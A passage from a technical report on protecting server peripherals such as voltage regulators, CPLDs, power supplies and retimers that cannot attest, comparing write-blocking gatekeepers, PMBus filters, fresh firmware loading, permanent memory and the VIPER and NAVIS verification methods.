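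The fifth premise depends almost entirely on the operator. The goal of the OCP specification is a list of all security-relevant devices, including those that cannot attest, but the specification does not cover how to find them. A search for SPDM devices may miss a regulator on PMBus. The best remedy is to compare the results with the manufacturer's parts list, but NVIDIA's list for the DGX H100 omits the regulators too.

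Preventing a part from running is also harder than detecting it. The platform can hold a network card in reset, but the power-up CPLD finishes loading before the platform root of trust starts, and the server cannot run without that CPLD. An operator can still keep the whole machine out of service or refuse to buy the model, but has to make that decision before the specification's checks.

### A programmable device that appears unchangeable

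One case in Palmer's policy list affects several of these premises. An operator has to decide whether to admit devices that nobody can update, and Palmer warns that smart devices "may be masquerading as immutable ones".

Suppose the operator exempts devices with fixed firmware from attestation because an attacker cannot rewrite them. A controller on the server returns no measurements and rejects every ordinary update command, so the operator classifies it as fixed. But the controller has flash memory and an undocumented programming command. An attacker uses that command to install new code that still rejects the ordinary update commands.

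The operator's test cannot distinguish this controller from one that is really fixed. In terms of probability,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | programmable) / P(result | fixed)

A fixed controller always rejects the update, and a programmable one can do the same if its firmware imitates a fixed one perfectly. In that case, rejection has probability 1 for both kinds of controller, so it does not change the odds that the part is programmable. If the operator estimated before the test that one such part in a thousand was programmable, that estimate is still right afterwards.

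The same mistake can happen without an attacker. A regulator may have no updatable program but still accept new settings over PMBus. A buyer who checks only whether the firmware is updatable would classify the regulator as exempt.

Better evidence has to come from outside the controller's replies. The chip maker can document every kind of rewritable memory and every programming interface, and a laboratory can examine sample parts. A device with fixed firmware could also carry an identity key and a certificate naming the exact model, which would make a substitute easier to detect, but this costs too much for most voltage regulators. Without such evidence, it is safer to treat the part as programmable and unmeasured.

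### What OpenPRoT adds

OpenPRoT is an open-source project that develops firmware for a platform root of trust, the chip at the centre of OCP's model. In its attestation design, the root of trust uses DICE for its own identity and can report platform devices as target environments when it requests their measurements over SPDM. The project also publishes code for MCTP, the transport that carries SPDM messages between management controllers.

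A shared implementation could reduce the number of private verifiers each manufacturer has to write, and outsiders can inspect how it treats a missing or invalid reply. That could help most with the fifth premise. The operator would still have to supply the list of expected parts and decide which failures should stop the server.

OpenPRoT cannot give a regulator or CPLD a root of trust. A server maker could add code that reads one of these parts over its management bus and includes the result in a report, but the limits on vouching would still apply. OpenPRoT's attestation design refers to SPDM 1.3 or later, whereas NVIDIA documents SPDM 1.1 for ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, so an integrator would also have to confirm that the firmware can negotiate the older version.

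## Protecting a controller that cannot be measured

A server cannot run without its regulators and its power-up CPLD, so an operator has to admit them even if they return no evidence. *Common Security Threats v1.0* (Edery, King and colleagues, 2020), the Open Compute Project's list of threats, advises against admitting devices that cannot attest. An operator who has to admit such a chip can still restrict who can change it. This can leave an attacker with no way to alter the chip, though it does not prove what the chip is running.

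### Blocking writes

The most direct protection is a trusted chip that every write to the other chips' permanent memory must pass through. Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds its servers this way. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, each server contains a separate computer called the Nitro Controller, which is the root of trust, and a Nitro Security Chip on the main board, which carries out the controller's decisions.

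1. When the server starts, the Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset.
2. The Nitro Controller checks its own firmware, then the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and the board's other firmware.
3. If everything is correct, the Security Chip releases the processors and the BMC.
4. While the server runs, the Security Chip intercepts every operation on the board's permanent storage and on its slow management buses, including I2C. Only the Nitro Controller can approve an update.

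AWS designed the Security Chip mainly for customers who rent a whole server, because no hypervisor (the software that separates virtual machines) stands between them and the hardware. The chip prevents the main processors from updating firmware, so a tenant should not be able to leave altered firmware behind for the next one. It also sits between the BMC and the main processor and can block traffic on their PCIe connection.

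Write blocking does not stop an attack that stays in working memory, such as the network-card takeover by Duflot's team. It also fails if an attacker can write to a chip's firmware memory by another route. AWS describes control over the slow buses, but a GPU or network card may accept new firmware over PCIe, so the card's own signature check still matters there. AWS (2026) says the chip also protects against physical attacks, but does not explain how it would stop someone from replacing a regulator.

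Everything also depends on the Nitro Controller. AWS reports a mathematical proof that the controller's code for reading network commands has no memory errors. The proof covers an important part of the controller's software, but not all of it.

AWS announced in 2024 that it would combine Nitro with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (Rama, 2024). AWS's general description of the Security Chip does not list the parts the chip protects, so a customer cannot tell whether it protects the regulators and CPLDs in those racks.

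### Filtering commands on management buses

A filter on a management bus can refuse some commands while still letting the BMC read temperatures, which blocking all traffic would prevent. Intel introduced Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR) as an option for its third-generation Xeon servers. According to Intel, PFR uses an FPGA to filter bus traffic, check firmware before any of it runs, and restore a good copy if it finds damage. Intel says PFR can protect power supply firmware as well as boot and BMC firmware, but does not specify whether the FPGA checks the firmware stored in the power supply or only refuses commands that would change it.

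Lattice, which makes programmable chips, sells a similar filter that works as a relay between the BMC and the power devices. The relay forwards commands from the BMC that are on a permitted list and drops the rest. It lets every read through, so monitoring continues as before.

The filter is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over the BMC, as in PMFault. A compromised PCIe card connected to the bus on the far side of the relay could still reach the regulators directly.

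The filter may also have to judge the number in a command as well as the command itself. On IBM's BlueRidge servers, the BMC sets regulator voltages from a configuration file with the standard PMBus command VOUT_COMMAND, as a file by McCarney (2024) shows. A filter that refused this command would break the normal start-up, while one that allowed it with any value would permit the attack. In the PMBus linear format,

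voltage = Y × 2^N

where Y is the number in the command and N is a setting in the regulator. If N is −12, a request for 1 volt has Y = 4,096, and a request for 0.845 volts, at which Chen and Oswald obtained wrong multiplications, has Y = 3,461. The filter could refuse any Y below 3,900, provided that it also stopped the attacker from changing N. A simpler rule would be to allow VOUT_COMMAND during start-up and refuse it until the next power cycle.

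Someone has to maintain the rules for each server model. According to Intel's January 2025 release notes for one server board, Intel added a group of bus addresses to the permitted list and changed the relay's timing to suit one model of power supply. A 2023 entry in Intel's notes for another server concerns the filter in a version with accelerator modules, so Intel has used such filters in accelerator servers too. A rule that is too strict can stop a genuine part from working, which gives engineers a reason to loosen the rule.

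A gatekeeper also has to read data from untrusted chips. NCC Group's *LeaPFRogging PFR Implementations* (2023) describes a review of Tektagon OpenEdition, an open-source version of PFR from the firmware company AMI. The reviewer found two flaws in one afternoon. The code that receives commands from the BMC stored incoming bytes in a 64-byte buffer without checking for the end, so a compromised BMC could overwrite up to 192 bytes beyond it. The code that reads public keys from flash used a length stored in that flash without validating it. AMI fixed the first flaw and part of the second by April 2023, and later said that the remaining faulty code was unused.

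More recent gatekeepers have had different mistakes. ASPEED's AST1060, a root-of-trust chip, has an SMBus filter and a flash-bus monitor, both of which appear in QEMU's *docs/system/arm/aspeed*. Liu's *fix(ast10x0-spim): correct control bits and mux polarity* repaired an open-source driver for this chip that had reversed the switch between the root of trust and the host, and had relied on a guess about how the chip encodes its filter rules. Buyers should therefore ask for tests showing that blocked commands fail, as well as a list of the rules.

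Someone with physical access to the server can defeat some of these protections. On one Intel board, a person who opens the case can move jumpers and then install older BIOS and BMC firmware, according to Intel's manual.

### Loading firmware afresh at every start

A chip that receives a new copy of its firmware at every start cannot keep altered firmware after a power cycle. Caliptra's streaming boot adds a check inside the chip, but a simpler chip can rely on the host to check the firmware file.

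Chromium's *Peripheral firmware security* sets rules for peripherals in laptops running Google's ChromeOS. The firmware file must be part of the system image that the laptop verifies when it boots. If the peripheral cannot check the file itself, it must also be able to refuse further updates as soon as start-up is over, and keep refusing until its power is cut. This prevents an attacker who later takes over the operating system from using the update mechanism to replace the firmware.

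Without that lock, the attacker could send the peripheral a malicious file at any time. The method also fails if a restart does not really reset the chip. Altered firmware could then keep running, accept the clean file and ignore it. Chromium's developers warn that it is hard to get the reset right for every processor and type of peripheral. This is harder in servers, because some parts stay on standby power while the host is off.

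### Permanent memory

A remote attacker cannot rewrite a chip whose one-time-programmable memory has no spare space left, no matter what else the attacker controls, including the BMC and the gatekeeper. The permanent locks on some voltage regulators and CPLDs protect the contents they cover in the same way.

A regulator with permanent settings may still accept a live voltage command, and someone with a soldering iron can replace the chip. The larger drawback is that nobody can fix a mistake in the settings. Chromium's rules make updatable firmware a security requirement for that reason. Permanent memory is therefore much better suited to a short table of voltage limits, which engineers can test thoroughly, than to a large program that handles messages from other chips.

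### Reading the firmware back

An operator who cannot prevent changes to a peripheral's firmware can still check for them. *Peripheral Firmware Verification*, an entry in a catalogue of defences by the US research organisation MITRE, describes the usual method, in which software on the host collects the firmware, hashes it, and compares the hash with a known value. The result is good evidence if the host reads the memory chip directly while the controller is in reset, but if the controller's own firmware handles the read, an attacker who has modified that firmware can make it return false data.

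Suppose a controller has 1,024 kilobytes of memory and its genuine firmware fills 600. An attacker adds 50 kilobytes of malicious code to the free space. When the host requests the memory's contents, the malicious code sends the genuine firmware and reports the free space as empty, so the hash matches the expected value.

The host could first fill the 424 free kilobytes with random data, which cannot be compressed, and expect to get it back. But an attacker can still compress the genuine firmware. Compressing it from 600 kilobytes to 450 leaves 150 kilobytes for malicious code, which can unpack the original piece by piece as it answers the host. Every byte the host receives is then correct, and the only sign of the attack is the extra time that unpacking takes.

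### VIPER: checking by timing

*VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) uses that extra time to check peripherals that have no security hardware. The host sends the peripheral a random number, which the peripheral must use to calculate a checksum of its own checking code within a strict time limit. If the checksum is correct and on time, the host treats the checking code as genuine and lets it hash the rest of the memory.

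The test works only if cheating is always slower, so the researchers designed the checksum code to leave an attacker no room:

- It uses all 31 of the processor's general registers, so any extra step first has to move data out to slower memory.
- It reads memory in an order that depends on earlier results, which prevents an attacker from preparing the answer in advance.
- The result depends on where the code and data are in memory, so a clean copy stored elsewhere gives a wrong checksum unless the attacker corrects each address.
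- Each block of code exactly fills the processor's 64-byte instruction cache, and extra instructions force it to fetch from outside the cache.

Li and colleagues tested this on a Netgear GA620 network card in a Sun server. They chose the card because its firmware was open source. It has two small 200-megahertz processors. An attacker who kept a clean copy in another part of the card's memory needed five more instructions and caused two more cache misses in each block. Each challenge ran three blocks, and the cheating added more than 280 nanoseconds.

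A network card could also cheat by sending the challenge to a faster computer. The researchers assumed the worst case, a helper that calculates the answer in no time at all. The card still has to send the challenge out and receive the reply. The smallest usable Ethernet frame is 72 bytes, so at 1 gigabit per second the two messages take

2 × 72 × 8 / 10⁹ seconds = 1,152 nanoseconds

The host's clock then shows the following times, in nanoseconds.

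| | Genuine card | Card with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between host and card | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| Card calculates the checksum | 827 | 0 |
| Messages between card and helper | 0 | 1,152 |
| Total | 2,202 | 2,527 |

The helper makes the reply 325 nanoseconds late. Measurements of a genuine card varied by only about 4 nanoseconds (one standard deviation), so a limit of 2,300 would separate the two clearly. In general, the host can detect a helper only if

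time to reach the helper and return > time to calculate the checksum

The calculation therefore has to be short. If the card ran six blocks per challenge, it would need about 1,650 nanoseconds. A cheating card could get the answer from its helper in 1,152 nanoseconds, wait about 500 more, and reply on time. A faster version did use six blocks per challenge. It kept the host and card in step and finished in about 2 milliseconds, not counting the final hash. That version would miss the theoretical best helper but catch the one the researchers built, a second computer on a direct cable, which took 43.7 microseconds per challenge.

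They also made the helper's job harder. The checksum consists of 26 numbers, but the card returns only one. The host reveals which one in its next challenge, just before the reply is due, so the helper has to send back every number the host might request.

The help might instead come from another chip in the same server. Suppose a slow controller needs 1 millisecond to compute its checksum but can get the answer from a compromised network card in 0.4 milliseconds. It can wait another 0.6 milliseconds before replying and pass the check. VIPER prevents this by checking the fastest devices first and keeping each one running its verified checking code until the host has checked all the others. No faster chip is then free to compute the slow controller's checksum for it.

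### Watching a network card's processor

Duflot and colleagues doubted in 2011 that timing methods suited network cards, because an earlier test had made an Apple keyboard unresponsive for up to two seconds and because a network card can easily contact another computer. They instead built NAVIS, a system in which the host continuously watches what the card's processor does.

The Broadcom card in the test had debugging registers that the host could access. NAVIS used them to run the card's processor one instruction at a time, performing up to three checks at each step.

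1. **Address:** is the next instruction in a part of memory that normally holds code? The team had found those areas by recording the card's activity during downloads, remote logins and management sessions.
2. **Content:** does the instruction match a copy that NAVIS saved when the card was known to be clean?
3. **Return:** when a routine finishes, does the processor go back to the place that called it? NAVIS keeps its own list of return addresses on the host, where the card cannot change it.

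An attacker who takes over running firmware usually has to inject code or redirect a return, so NAVIS's checks can catch an attack that a measurement at boot would miss. In testing, NAVIS raised no false alarms while a Dell laptop exchanged ordinary traffic for several days, and it detected all three attacks the team sent. That is a small sample, and all three attacks exploited the same flaw. The researchers acknowledged that they could mostly only reason about how well NAVIS would work against other attacks. An attack that changed data without diverting the program would go undetected.

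NAVIS kept one of the host's processor cores fully busy, even when no traffic arrived. Ordinary traffic still reached 250,000 packets a second, because the card's processor did not handle it. The rate of management packets, which passed through that processor, fell from about 11,000 a second to barely 250.

### Why neither method became standard

Both methods rely on a trustworthy operating system on the host. A cloud provider that has rented out a whole server does not have one until the tenant leaves.

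VIPER also needs exact knowledge of the hardware. Li and colleagues could not get enough information from manufacturers to check even one complete computer, and nobody has a general way to prove that a checksum program is the fastest possible. If an attacker finds a faster one, they can use the time saved to hide the cheating. Faster networks also shrink the margin. At the 400 gigabits per second of a ConnectX-7, two 72-byte frames take 2.9 nanoseconds instead of 1,152. Cables and circuits add some delay, but the designer would have to know the smallest possible delay and fit the whole calculation inside it. In a GPU server, the GPUs would have to stop work while the host checked every slower chip.

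NAVIS depends on open debugging access. Makers of secure devices try to close this access, and SPDM measurements can report it as a warning sign when it is open. NAVIS also benefited from simple firmware that ran one task at a time and always called its routines at fixed addresses.

Li and colleagues designed VIPER on the premise that security hardware was too expensive for peripherals. Network cards, where VIPER worked best, have since gained roots of trust, which removed its main use there. The chips that still lack a root of trust are mostly small, slow and poorly documented, and timing-based verification works worst on those.

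A 2015 thesis by one of VIPER's designers, *Verifying the System State for the Absence of Malware on Commodity Platforms*, describes existing software methods as unable to cover the features of newer embedded hardware. *One for All and All for One* (2024), which cites *VIPER*, covers control-flow attestation for embedded devices, in which a device reports the path its program took. This is close to what NAVIS checked, but it usually needs a protected part of the device to record the path, and a simple power controller has none. There appears to be no direct successor from 2024 to 2026 that anyone has tested on a server's small controllers. Practical effort has instead gone into gatekeepers such as the AST1060.

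### Matching the methods to the controllers

The table leaves out VIPER and NAVIS, because neither has a version for any of these parts.

| | Gatekeeper on the bus | Fresh load at every start | Permanent memory | Reading back from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulators | Yes, if it checks values | Settings only | Yes, for limits and calibration | Yes, if fixed circuits answer |
| Power supplies | Yes | No | Only for protection limits | Rarely, because their own firmware answers |
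| CPLDs | Yes, on every programming route | No | Yes, but nobody can repair them | Only if the chip allows reading |
| Retimers | Yes, in front of the EEPROM | Yes, if the chip supports it | Possible | Yes, from the EEPROM |

The best protection for a voltage regulator combines a permanent lock on its voltage limits and calibration with a filter for the live commands it still accepts. The lock protects against a compromised BMC even if the filter has a flaw. The filter is still necessary because a voltage within the fixed limits can be too low for the speed at which the processor is running.

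Power supplies need firmware updates, so permanently locking the whole program is a poor choice. OpenBMC's update code sends firmware blocks and a restart command to the supply over I2C. A gatekeeper could refuse those commands except during an approved update and hash each image as it passed, giving the operator a record of what the server had sent to the supply. These checks would not detect a spare supply that someone altered before plugging it in, so the operator would have to reinstall the firmware on each new unit by a method that does not rely on the firmware already there.

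CPLDs depend most on write blocking, because they start too early to be loaded fresh at each boot and a lock often prevents reading back their contents. The gatekeeper has to control writes from the main processor as well as from the BMC. On Intel boards where one chip is both the CPLD and the gatekeeper, that chip has to verify its own updates because no separate gatekeeper protects it.

Retimers that load from a separate EEPROM can be protected in the most ways. The BMC on Meta's Harma board can already connect to the retimer's EEPROM to write it, and the same connection could let a trusted chip read the contents while the retimer is in reset. Reading a 256-kilobyte EEPROM at the usual I2C speed would take about six seconds. If each of the ten retimers in a DGX H100 had an EEPROM that size, reading them all would take about a minute. However, existing gatekeepers may not cover retimers.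 Intel's release notes for a server with PFR list firmware versions for Astera Labs retimers, but Intel does not name retimers among the parts that PFR protects.
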